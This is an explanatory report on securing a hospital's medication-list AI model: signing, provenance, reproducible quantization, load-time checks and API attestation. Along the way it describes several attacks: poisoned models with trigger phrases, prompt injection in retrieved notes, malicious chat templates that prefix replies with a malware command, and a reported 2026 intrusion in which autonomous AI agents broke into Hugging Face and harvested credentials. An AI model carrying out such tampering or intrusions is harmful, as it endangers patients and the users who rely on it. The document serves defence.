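The table assumes that the hospital has set up each control properly. For the signature check, this means the hospital obtained the original hash or public key from the developer, not from whoever supplied the file.

| Failure | Hash or signature check | Provenance record | Other ways to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the weights after release | Detects it | Narrows down who handled the file | Questions about the planted fact |
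| Someone fine-tunes the model on harmful answers | Misses it if that person signs the result | Leads to the data and its supplier | Tests on the hospital's own task; the interaction checker |
| False articles enter the original training data | Misses it | Helps find the source and other affected models | Screening answers against a medical knowledge base |
| Someone adds malicious instructions to the agent | Detects it only if the check covers the instructions | Identifies who changed them and when | Tests on the whole assistant |
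| Real visits produce false records | Misses it | Confirms the visits, not the histories | Comparison across many patients |
| The server loads an old version | Detects it only if the check requires the current version | Identifies the current version | Comparison with the current version's answers |
| Staff use the model on unsuitable patients | Misses it | Gives the tested population, if someone recorded it | Tests on the new patients |
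| The approved formula is unfair | Misses it | Identifies the formula behind each result | Comparison of outcomes between groups |

Even good testing cannot replace the other controls, partly because the usual tests are too general. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on how hospitals should supervise these systems, concludes from the poisoning experiments that benchmark scores cannot be the main indicator of safety. It also argues that, for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, malicious instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, and recommends checking the provenance of retrieved content.

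Even a test on the hospital's own task can miss a poisoned model that misbehaves only when a record contains a trigger, a phrase chosen by the attacker. The hospital can't try every phrase, so its protection against triggers depends heavily on knowing who supplied the training data and who has handled the weights since.

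## How does signing a model work, and what does a valid signature prove?

A model usually comes as a folder of files, and one signature should cover the whole folder. The folder contains the weights (which may fill several files), a configuration file, a tokenizer that splits text into the tokens the model reads, and often a chat template. The chat template is a short script that arranges the instructions and the patient's data into the model's input. If a developer signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature would still verify.

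The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a signing format for such folders in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format puts one signature on the full set of files. A valid OMS signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed exactly these files. The hospital still has to find out whose key it is and check that the signed set includes every file that affects the assistant's answers.

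### Five steps from folder to verified model

Suppose the volunteer who quantized the discharge assistant's model signs the copy. The volunteer's signing program carries out the first four steps, and the hospital carries out the fifth.

1. **Hash every file.** The program can hash several files at once, and it can split a very large file into portions and hash each portion.
2. **Build the manifest.** The program lists each file's name and hash in a fixed order and layout. Without a fixed layout, two programs could write the same list differently, and the signature would fail for no good reason.
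3. **Sign the manifest.** The manifest contains all the hashes, so one signature covers all the files.
4. **Store the signature bundle.** The program writes the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check it into a separate file. It leaves the model files as they were, so the method works for any model format.
5. **Verify.** The hospital's program checks the signer, the signature and the files.

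The first three steps amount to this:

- manifest = (name 1, SHA-256(file 1)), …, (name n, SHA-256(file n))
- signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

The hospital should accept the model only if all of the following hold:

- the signer named in the bundle = the signer the hospital expects
- Verify(public key, manifest, signature) = valid
- SHA-256(file on disk) = the hash in the manifest, for every file

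*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), puts the check on the signer first. Hashing gigabytes of weights is pointless if the hospital would not trust the signer. The guide recommends verifying the model right after download and, ideally, again just before the server loads it.

### One changed file

To make the assistant respond faster, a technician at the hypothetical hospital cuts the maximum answer length in the model's settings file from 2,000 tokens to 200. Short medication lists come out as before, but the list for a patient on fifteen drugs now stops partway, and a busy pharmacist might not notice that the last few drugs are missing.

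At the next check, the server compares the files with the signed manifest. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 9c41e7… | 9c41e7… |
| Weights, part 2 | 03bd5a… | 03bd5a… |
| Tokenizer | e2770f… | e2770f… |
| Chat template | 58a6c1… | 58a6c1… |
| Settings | b19f42… | 7d08e3… |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because nobody changed the manifest. But the settings file no longer matches its hash in the manifest, so verification fails and the server should refuse to load the model. The technician can't fix this by typing the new hash into the manifest, since that would invalidate the signature. If the hospital wants the shorter limit, someone with authority to approve it has to test the changed model and sign a new manifest with the hospital's own key.

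The failed check shows which file changed but not why. A failing disk or an attacker would have produced the same result, so the hospital should restore the signed copy and then investigate.

The server should also check for files the manifest does not list. An added file changes none of the existing hashes, but the software might still load it. CoSAI suggests that model-sharing sites could reject uploads with such files, and a hospital can apply the same rule.

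### A valid signature from the wrong person

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal information from text. A hospital might well want such a model for de-identifying clinical notes. An impostor soon published a fake on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the account name Open-OSS. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the fake copied the real model's description almost word for word and installed a program that stole data from Windows computers. The fake reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the impostor may have inflated that number to make it look trustworthy.

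If the impostor had also signed the files through Sigstore with an ordinary account, the hospital's program would have found a valid signature and a matching hash for every file. It could have detected the fake only by comparing the signer's identity with OpenAI's signing identity, and it could do that only if it had been configured with the expected signer.

The OMS verification command for Sigstore has one field for the signer's expected identity and another for the login service that confirms it. It needs both because an account name identifies a signer only in combination with the service that issued it. Staff can defeat the check by copying these values from the signature bundle or from the page where they found the model. An impostor who copies a real model's description can easily add a line naming their own account as the official signer. The hospital should take the expected identity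 from a source the impostor does not control, such as the developer's own website or a contract, and record it before anyone downloads the model.

A certificate that arrives in the same folder as the model doesn't prove who signed the model, because an impostor could have made the certificate too. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the company's certificate from its model catalogue, which also supplies the models. This protects against changes made after download or on another site. It would be weaker against someone who controlled the catalogue and could replace both the model and the certificate, so a careful hospital would get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it.

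### Keys for a clinical network without internet access

A hospital may keep its clinical systems on a network with no internet connection. OMS allows several kinds of keys, which differ in what staff have to bring into that network and keep up to date.

| Option | What the clinical server needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The signer's own key pair | The signer's public key | Staff must remove the key by hand if someone steals the private half |
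| Certificate chain | The certification authority's root certificate and its lists of cancelled certificates | The lists go out of date |
| Sigstore | Sigstore's own public keys, plus the expected account and login service | Nobody on the closed network can watch the public log |

A signature made with a bare key pair is the simplest to check offline, but signers often manage keys badly. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that only 73% of the signatures from 2023 on Maven Central, a registry of Java software, were valid. Problems with public keys, mostly expired or missing ones, caused more than 99% of the failures. Some developers had signed with a key that had already expired.

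A certification authority can revoke a certificate if the signing key is stolen, but a server without internet access can't detect this until someone loads an updated revocation list. If the certificate has expired since the model was signed, the server also needs a trusted timestamp to confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

Sigstore's log supplies that timestamp. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the signer can store the certificate and a proof of inclusion next to the model, so the offline hospital does not have to contact the log. The proof consists of the hashes needed to recompute the log's signed top value from the model's entry. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so a log with a billion entries needs a proof of only about 30 hashes.

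One drawback of the closed network is that the hospital depends on the developer to watch the log for false entries and send a warning. Someone then has to carry that warning to the clinical server.

The most practical arrangement is probably a separate machine that has internet access and receives all new models. It verifies the developer's signature against the expected signer. The hospital then signs the same manifest with its own key, and the clinical server needs only the hospital's public key. An attacker who took over the receiving machine could approve anything, so the hospital should keep its signing key elsewhere and keep the developer's original bundle for anyone who wants to repeat the check.

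A hospital that trains or adapts its own models could also run a private Sigstore service, which OMS supports. But a single hospital that produces only a few models a year would gain little from the extra work.

### What the signer is claiming

CoSAI treats each signature as a claim by somebody, and sorts the claims by what they assert. For the assistant's quantized model, they might read as follows:

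- **Integrity:** these files have these hashes, according to the volunteer.
- **Provenance:** a named program made them from the developer's original weights, according to the volunteer.
- **Property:** the model passed the medication-list test, according to the hospital's pharmacy department.

The last claim comes from a different signer because the pharmacy department ran the test. If a claim turns out to be false, the hospital can stop accepting that signer's claims. A basic OMS signature covers only the integrity claim.

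The organization that signs a model may not be the one that trained it. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1, but the copy in NVIDIA's catalogue is signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so its signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. A hospital that wants to know whether they match Meta's release needs evidence from Meta. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends another signed statement at publication.

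CoSAI's guide sets out three maturity levels for organisations that sign models. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the assistant.

| Level | What the signatures record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | Who signed these files | The volunteer signs the quantized copy |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Which signed parts a model came from | The volunteer's statement points to the developer's signature on the original weights |
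| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | How people made and tested the model, in a form that software can check against rules | The server refuses any model without a signed result from the pharmacy's test |

The hospital can't reach the second level alone, because the volunteer has no signature to refer to if the developer never signed the original weights. CoSAI expects organisations at different levels to exchange models for some time, and says that software will have to handle missing links and still run whatever checks it can. When the guide was published in September 2025, the OMS tools mainly supported the first level, and signed provenance statements were planned for later releases.

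### Templates and configuration files outside the signature

A developer who signs only the weights leaves the other files open to change. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested an attack that left the model's weights and training data untouched. The attack altered the wrapper, which is the code that prepares the model's input and formats its answer, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. Together, the two files changed the answer after the model had written it, which made the change hard to find by inspecting either file alone.

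The researchers tested this attack on fifteen models. For the five in their main results, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 75% to 82% when a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper and configuration. The drop is puzzling because a check on the weights should not affect code that runs afterwards, so its exact size is weak evidence. A signature over the full bundle would block the attack because the altered files would no longer match the manifest.

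For ethical reasons, the team made only mild changes, such as adding a banner, rewording a disclaimer or reordering recommendations. The disclaimer change worked every time. Reordering worked in only 17% of cases, largely because many test answers contained no list to reorder. The discharge assistant always produces lists, so an attacker would have more chances to reorder them. On six of the seven benchmarks, scores moved by less than two percentage points, so general benchmarks would probably miss this kind of tampering too.

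Criminals have since used templates in a similar way. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five models with malicious chat templates, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. In two of them, the template made the model begin every reply with a command that, if run, would install a program for controlling the user's computer.

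These five models used GGUF, a format that stores the template in the same file as the weights. A signature on the file would therefore have covered the template, but it would still have been valid because the publisher itself had put the malicious template there. The two models received their harmful template in an update on 26 November, so a hospital that compared the update's hash with one recorded for the version it had approved would have seen a mismatch. The earlier version already contained the hidden program, but not yet an instruction for the model to run it.

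For the discharge assistant, this means finding out who controls each file that affects its answers. The model's folder needs a signature from whoever made the quantized copy, the agent's code needs one from the software vendor, and the agent's instructions need one from the hospital. OMS also lets users verify only the files they need, for instance when a folder contains the same model in several formats. This saves time, but it creates the same gap as partial signing if the software loads a file the user didn't verify.

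### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). The agents got in through a malicious dataset, part of which abused a configuration file to run code on Hugging Face's machines. They then collected credentials and moved into other internal systems.

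Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that it hosts. It made a stronger statement about its own software packages, saying it had verified them as clean. The difference matters to a hospital that downloaded a model that weekend, because an investigation can fail to find evidence either because nothing happened or because the evidence is missing. Dubach makes a related point about the later findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The intruders may have had the access to send out an unauthorised package even though none went out.

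If the developer had signed the model before the break-in, with a key kept away from Hugging Face, the hospital could have checked the hashes of its own copy against the signed ones. A match would have shown that the intruders had not altered those files, whatever access they had gained. A hash published on Hugging Face itself would be less useful, because an intruder who could replace the model might also be able to replace the hash. Even without a signature, a hospital that had recorded the hash of an earlier download could compare it with the hash of the new copy.

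CoSAI's claim that model signing completely eliminates the risk from a malicious or compromised distributor holds only if the hospital checks the developer's signature itself and the distributor cannot produce one. It would not hold if the distributor signed models on behalf of its users and an intruder took over the signing service.

### The fake models of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 a new account on Hugging Face published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". Its name suggested an adapted version of Meta's Llama, but its files contained a program for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the security firm JFrog's findings. The configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's code. If the user had allowed code supplied with the model to run, the attacker's code would run before the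 software read any weights.

Five hours later the same account published a second fake with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two posed as usable models. The others were tests or places to store stolen data, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. According to JFrog, an AI agent had built and uploaded the fakes under the direction of an unidentified person.

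In July the concern was that an intruder might have altered a genuine model. In November the account's owner supplied the harmful files from the start, so the account's signature would have been valid and all the hashes would have matched. Requiring Meta's signature would not quite solve the problem either, because others legitimately publish adapted versions of Llama. A list of accepted signers would have kept both fakes out.

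The hospital has to apply the list before the software opens the model, because opening a malicious one could be enough to run the attacker's program. Rules about a model's contents can add protection. CoSAI gives the example of banning models in pickle, a file format that can run code when software loads it. The hospital could also refuse any model that needs permission to run its own code. That rule would have stopped the second fake, which a pickle ban would have missed because it contained no pickle files.

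### How many models carry signatures?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Customers see a "Signed" label and can verify the files with open-source tools.

The evidence for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, is weaker. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google integrated OMS into Kaggle, but then describes an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, the site automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, so developers did not have to manage keys or change how they work. This approach requires more trust in the site. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that when a registry signs on a developer's behalf, users can't detect a malicious change the registry made while handling the files.

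The same researchers counted signatures on Hugging Face in 2023. The site supported signatures on commits, which are individual changes to a repository, but not on the finished set of model files. In repositories with at least five commits, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits had a signature, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. A valid signature showed only who had made that change, and the next change might be unsigned. The count predates OMS, so it doesn't show how many models have an OMS signature today.

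Developers signed 97.1% of files in 2023 on Maven Central, which requires signatures, compared with 1.0% on Docker Hub, where signing was optional. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no measurable increase in signing after new government guidance or well-known attacks such as SolarWinds, in which intruders inserted malicious code into widely used software. The study design can't prove that the requirement caused the difference, but the results suggest that model-sharing sites could raise signing rates far more by requiring signatures than by warning developers about attacks.

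A hospital that chooses an unsigned model can still build a manifest and sign it when the safety committee approves the files, so that it can detect any later change to them.

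## Can a hospital tell that the model it is running is the one that was signed?

A hospital that holds the model's files can tell whether it is running the signed model, provided it converts the signed weights itself and checks the files as the server loads them. If it rents a model over the internet instead, it can't yet be certain and has to combine the provider's assurances with its own regular tests.

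The discharge-medication assistant runs a copy of the model that a volunteer quantized, so the developer's signature on the original weights does not cover the file on the hospital's server.

### From signed weights to a quantized copy

A quantization program divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a short code for each weight. Multiplying the scale by the code gives roughly the original weight. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, often using an importance matrix (statistics from running the model on sample text) to determine which errors matter most.

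The resulting file depends on more than the original weights:

- the recipe, meaning how many bits each part of the model gets
- the importance matrix, if the converter used one
- the tokenizer, chat template and other parts that are not weights
- the environment, meaning the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it and the type of processor

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many popular quantized models an outsider could recreate exactly from what their publishers disclose. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that had no model weights. For the other 198 they calculated an independent verifiability rate:

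- rate = files that a third party can recreate bit for bit / files examined

Liu and Tsai checked whether the publishers of 198 GGUF files had disclosed every input, including the environment, and found that none had. The GGUF format has no field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai did not try to rebuild all 198 files, and their result does not mean that anyone had tampered with the files or that nobody could recreate them.

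They therefore also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen cards named the version of the conversion program, but none named the compiler or the type of processor. The other inputs, the original weights and any importance matrix, appeared to be available for 148 of the 198. This is an upper estimate because for an adapted model it counts the parent model's weights.

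### Recreating eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild the 4-bit and 8-bit files from four of these repositories, all from one publisher that discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they recreated one of the eight files.

The first of two missing details was the exact recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard 4-bit recipe, but the publisher had kept some parts of the newer models at higher precision. This detail is easy to recover because anyone can read the actual choices from the finished file.

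The other missing detail was a compiler setting. To calculate a × b + c, some processors can round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results differ very slightly, but this can make the program choose a different scale for a block, which changes the codes stored there.

With both details supplied, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of the eight files on an x86 machine, the type found in most servers. On an Apple computer with a different type of processor, they recreated five. Two of the three failures there were harmless because the differing bytes represented the same numbers. The third file, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, failed on both machines. It came from an older version of the conversion program, which adapts to the processor of the machine that builds it, and none of the six builds they tried gave the same result.

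Quantization, described earlier as deterministic, can therefore produce different files on different machines. In a separate test, the same program on the same machine produced an identical file in all ten runs, but the default builds on two machines produced different files for three of the four formats tested. If the hospital repeats the volunteer's conversion and gets a different hash, the only reason may be that it used a different computer.

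The importance matrix causes a similar problem. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tables. A publisher who wants others to check a conversion has to supply the matrix itself.

Turning off the single-rounding shortcut made the output in each of the four tested formats identical on both machines. It raised perplexity by 0.06%, within the measurement error. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp, the conversion program, was still open in September 2026. Even if it is adopted, publishers would need to record the program's version and settings.

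### Why the volunteer's signature is not enough

The volunteer could sign the quantized file, but a dishonest volunteer could alter some weights during the conversion and still produce a valid signature. The developer signed a different file, so neither signature links the quantized copy to the original weights.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest containing the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the environment and the other parts. Independent volunteers could then rebuild the file and publish signed results in a transparency log. The hospital would only have to check the log to see whether their hashes matched.

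A check that accepts small differences between the volunteer's file and a rebuilt one can miss tampering. In the tests, two untampered builds differed in only 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts, whereas changing a 4-bit code usually moves a weight much further. A statistical check can use this gap, but it has to allow the largest difference that untampered builds produce. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could scatter about two million minimal changes without setting off the check.

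A carefully placed change can be far smaller and still alter a model's answers. Liu and Tsai altered the numbers that represent a single word in the model, keeping every change below the check's threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method also worked on a second question but failed on a third, so changing one word's numbers within the threshold isn't always enough. Liu and Tsai did not test medical questions, but their result is reason enough not to accept a prescribing model just because it is nearly identical to the original.

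### Checking a random sample of blocks

Rebuilding only a random sample of blocks would save work, but it is a poor way to find a small change. Suppose a file has 10,000 blocks and an attacker has altered 10 of them. Each random draw has a 0.1% chance of hitting an altered block and a 99.9% chance of missing. If the hospital draws with replacement, so that it may pick the same block twice:

- chance that k draws all miss = 0.999^k
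- 0.999^k falls to 0.05 when k = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The hospital needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding the attack. If it never picks the same block twice, about 2,600 are enough. With only one altered block, however, it would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000.

Real models have many more blocks. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with seven billion weights has about 27 million, and that finding an attack on 100 of them with 95% probability could take about 810,000 checks. The hospital would also have to download the original weights to compare with the sample, so it might as well rebuild the whole file.

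### Doing the conversion in-house

The hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by converting the model itself instead of using the volunteer's copy. It downloads the developer's weights, verifies the developer's signature, runs the conversion on its own machine and signs the result. Its file doesn't have to match anyone else's, so differences between computers no longer matter. It should still record the program version and settings, and test the new file as it would any other model. For an eight-billion-parameter model, this means handling 16 gigabytes once per release, which seems like little work to remove an unknown person from the chain.

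Neither an in-house conversion nor an exact rebuild protects the hospital if the original weights are malicious. Researchers have described attacks in which a model behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization. These attacks don't require tampering with the conversion, so rebuilding the file reproduces them. Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one such attack on a small model and did not get it to work. The possibility is still another reason to test the quantized copy as well as the original.

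### Checking the files when the server loads them

Even if the hospital has signed the right file, its server must still load that file. Many organisations run their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts programs, moves them between machines and adds copies when demand rises. Kubernetes can check a program's signature before starting it, but the model is often stored separately from the program. In that case, another component downloads the model after the check, each time a new copy of the server starts.

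*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this problem in KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. A check made before the download can inspect the model's address but not the bytes that will arrive from it, and somebody could replace the file after the check. Only the component that downloads the model can compare what arrived with what the hospital approved.

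The early check becomes useful if the hospital packages the model in the same format as its programs and refers to it by hash. The system that fetches the package identifies it by that hash, so the delivered files match the approved reference. Packaging also speeds up restarts, because the machine keeps a copy of the model. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140-gigabyte model, a new server instance was ready in about 12 seconds when the model was already stored, compared with 41 minutes when it had to download the model again.

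For models that remain loose files in storage, Kliukovkin proposes that KServe's download component should verify the hash or signature and hand over the model only if the check succeeds. The proposal was still under review, and some of its details matter a great deal to a hospital:

- **Any failure of the check stops the server.** A missing signature or a crashed checking program counts as a failure. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the storage could simply delete the signature.
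- **The policy names the expected model and, where possible, its version.** This keeps out old releases, whose signatures are still valid.
- **A warning-only mode is temporary.** It helps staff find unsigned models before they enforce the rule, but it protects nobody, because the server loads the model anyway.

The strict rule also lets an attacker stop the assistant by damaging the file or its signature. Stopping is the better failure for a tool that drafts medication lists, since pharmacists can write the lists themselves for a day. A hospital that could not manage without a system would need a verified spare copy.

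The time hashing adds depends on when it is done. Downloading 140 gigabytes took 37 minutes in Kliukovkin's tests, and hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Hashing it in a second pass added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. The assistant's file is only about 4 gigabytes, so even a second pass would be quick. The tests ran on a single machine and did not measure how long it takes to check signatures.

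After the files are checked at download, another program that shares the model's storage area or an administrator with access could still alter them. If the model server alone crashes and restarts, Kubernetes does not repeat the download step, so the server reloads the files without a new check. Kliukovkin's design reduces the risk by giving the model server read-only access, but it relies on the hospital to control everything else on that machine.

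### A check in the wrong place: the Diffusers flaws

In July 2026 security researchers published a real example, in Hugging Face's Diffusers library, of a check that ran at a different time from the load. Diffusers runs models that generate images, video and audio. The medication assistant wouldn't use it, but any software that downloads models could have the same flaw.

Some models come with their own code, and Diffusers has a setting called trust_remote_code that should block this code unless the user allows it. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, reported that a malicious model could run code on the user's machine even with the setting off. The Hacker News quotes their explanation that the check took place entirely in the first phase of loading. In simplified form, the process was:

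1. Download the configuration file and check whether it calls for custom code.
2. Download the rest of the model in a second request.
3. Load the model, including any code the library now finds.

An attacker who changed the configuration between the first two steps could get code past the check. The US vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-45804* (NVD, 2026) classes this as a "time-of-check time-of-use" flaw, in which something is checked and then used after it may have changed. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), and the attack worked only on a first download. But the owner of a popular model could switch the configuration back and forth and catch some users by chance.

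Another flaw did not depend on timing. When the user named no custom code, the library turned the empty value into the word "None" and looked for a file called None.py. The check ignored that file, so an attacker only had to include one.

A third group of flaws arose because the developers had put the check in the download function. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), any route that avoided this function also avoided the check. One such route was loading a model from a local folder. A hospital might consider this the safest option, especially on a network without internet access.

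Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026 with version 0.38.0, which moved the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran, the researchers' company, also found a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language and other models. Mascellino reports that Hugging Face has acknowledged that flaw.

A signed manifest would have stopped some of these attacks. If the hospital downloads a model once, compares every file with the manifest and loads the model only from a read-only folder, a later change on the website can't affect the hospital's copy. The manifest would not help if None.py was already in the folder when the safety committee approved it, so someone also has to look through the folder for program files before signing.

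### Models that run on someone else's machines

A hospital that rents a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a provider's computers, has no model file to hash. The provider may change the model, as happened with GPT-4, or a reseller may quietly substitute a cheaper one. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. About 46% of the tested connections failed a check of the model's identity, and researchers had used such services in 187 papers.

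The hospital has five ways to gain some assurance.

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | What the hospital must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The provider has agreed to supply a named version | New tests when the provider retires that version | The provider's word |
| Statistical tests | Answers still resemble earlier ones | Many repeated requests, and staff time to mark answers | That the provider treats test requests like real ones |
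| Signed responses | A named party gave this answer to this request | About a millisecond per answer in a prototype | The signer |
| Trusted hardware | Approved software is running on a genuine protected processor | Some loss of speed and a complex installation | The chip maker, and whoever approved the software |
| Cryptographic proofs | The answer came from one specific set of weights | Far more computation than the answer itself | The proof method, and the link between those weights and the tested model |

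**Version pinning** means requesting a dated version of a model instead of the newest one, so the assistant doesn't change on the day the provider releases an upgrade. The hospital still can't see which weights the provider uses, so the contract should require notice of any change, including changes to filters or hidden instructions.

The hospital can run **statistical tests** without the provider's help. It stores the model's answers to a set of synthetic patient records at approval, and later sends the same kind of records again. Suppose the model produces a correct list for 95% of 200 records at approval and 90% of another 200 a month later. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so the 5-point fall could still be chance. With 1,000 records each time, the standard error is about 1.2 points and the same fall would be convincing. The hospital therefore needs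 a large test set to detect a modest decline, and even a large set could miss a change that affects only a rare drug.

Researchers have also developed tests that compare a service's answers with those of a reference copy, and "fingerprinting" questions that help identify the model behind a service. Neither is conclusive. In the audit that Guan cites, some services appeared to run the right model but still behaved differently from the official one, so a test on the hospital's own task is more useful than a fingerprint.

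**Signed responses** link an answer to the request that produced it. AEX, the protocol that Guan proposes, adds a signature to ordinary API responses. The hospital sends its request with a nonce, a random value used once, and the provider returns the answer with a signed statement. Leaving out some details, the statement works like this:

- request value = SHA-256(request, nonce)
- response value = SHA-256(response)
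- signature = Sign(provider's private key, request value and response value)

The hospital recomputes both values and verifies the signature. If a reseller swapped the requested model for a cheaper one, the request value will not match, provided the hospital chose to include the model's name in the signed part. If the provider sends a long answer in pieces, AEX links them in a chain of hashes, so the hospital can detect, for example, that a medication list is missing its last few drugs.

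A request may also change for legitimate reasons, such as when a hospital gateway removes the patient's name before passing the request on. The gateway can sign a receipt that links the original request to the altered one, so the hospital can distinguish this change from interference.

An AEX signature does not prove which weights the provider used or whether it added hidden instructions. A dishonest provider could run a different model and sign the answer. The signature does make it harder for the provider to deny having sent that answer, which could matter in an investigation. Verification took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in Guan's tests, but those tests used a simulated provider on a single computer and no real language model.

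**Trusted hardware** offers evidence about the provider's machine. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, isolated from the rest of the computer and from its administrators. The processor measures the program, typically by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the chip maker. Before sending any patient data, the hospital compares the signed measurement with the value it expects. This exchange is called remote attestation.

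*Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025) describes a fictional hospital that wants to use a start-up's model to classify mammograms. The hospital doesn't want the start-up to see its images, and the start-up doesn't want to hand over its model. They agree to use a protected area on Google's cloud, and the hospital's software checks the attestation before it uploads an image. Amanna and Shinde, who work for Google Cloud, present a design without measurements, but they acknowledge that protected processing can slow a system down and requires specialist skills.

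The attestation identifies the model only if it covers the weights as well as the program. For example, the measured program can contain the approved model's hash and load only a model that matches it. The hospital also needs someone it trusts to inspect that program, because the hardware can show that the approved program ran but not that it works correctly. Liu and Tsai likewise treat the hardware's isolation as an assumption they cannot prove.

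Attestation and signed responses would work well together. Guan suggests using attestation to verify the machine, then having that machine sign each answer. The hospital would then know which software was running and that a particular medication list came from it.

**Cryptographic proofs of inference** would remove the need to trust the provider or its hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that it obtained the answer by running those weights on the hospital's request. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the weights. Generating a proof for a large language model still takes far too much computation to do for every patient.

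Other methods require less computation. The provider sends a short summary of the intermediate numbers from the model's calculation, and someone with the same weights repeats the calculation and compares. The hospital could not do this itself for a commercial model whose weights are secret, but an independent auditor with access to them could check a sample of the model's answers.

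## How is the origin of training data recorded and checked?

A developer can describe a training dataset in a standard format and record a hash of its contents, so that any later change can be detected. It is much harder to show that a particular model was trained on that dataset alone. Few hospitals get as far as checking this, because most developers publish little about their data.

Suppose the hypothetical hospital and four others want the discharge assistant to make fewer mistakes. They decide to fine-tune its model on 1,048,576 old discharge records, each pairing a patient's notes with the medication list a pharmacist approved.

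### What a dataset record should contain

In *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists' trust in AI, 9 of 18 participants wanted to know which patient population the training data came from. They expected a model to work better if those patients resembled their own.

The source of training data matters even if every record is accurate. Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran (2026), in *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship*, give the example of a university hospital that treats sepsis aggressively. A model trained there learns different signals than one trained at a community hospital, and better record-keeping would not remove the difference. They also ask who is responsible for a model that was trained on data from five health systems and now runs in fifty.

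For the discharge records, a useful description would cover at least seven items.

| Item | Example entry | What a later user can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source institution | Five named hospitals, with the number of records from each | Whether one hospital's prescribing habits dominate |
| Collection period | January 2020 to December 2024 | Which newer drugs the model has never seen |
| Consent or legal basis | Approval from each hospital's research committee; patients may opt out | Whether this use is allowed, and whose records must leave the next version |
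| De-identification | The program used, its version and its settings | What the program removed or altered |
| Labelling | One pharmacist approved each list; a second checked 5% of them | How far to trust the "correct" answers |
| Exclusions | Children, and patients transferred to other hospitals | Which patients the model has no experience of |
| Version | Version 3, with its hash and the changes since version 2 | Exactly which data the other entries describe |

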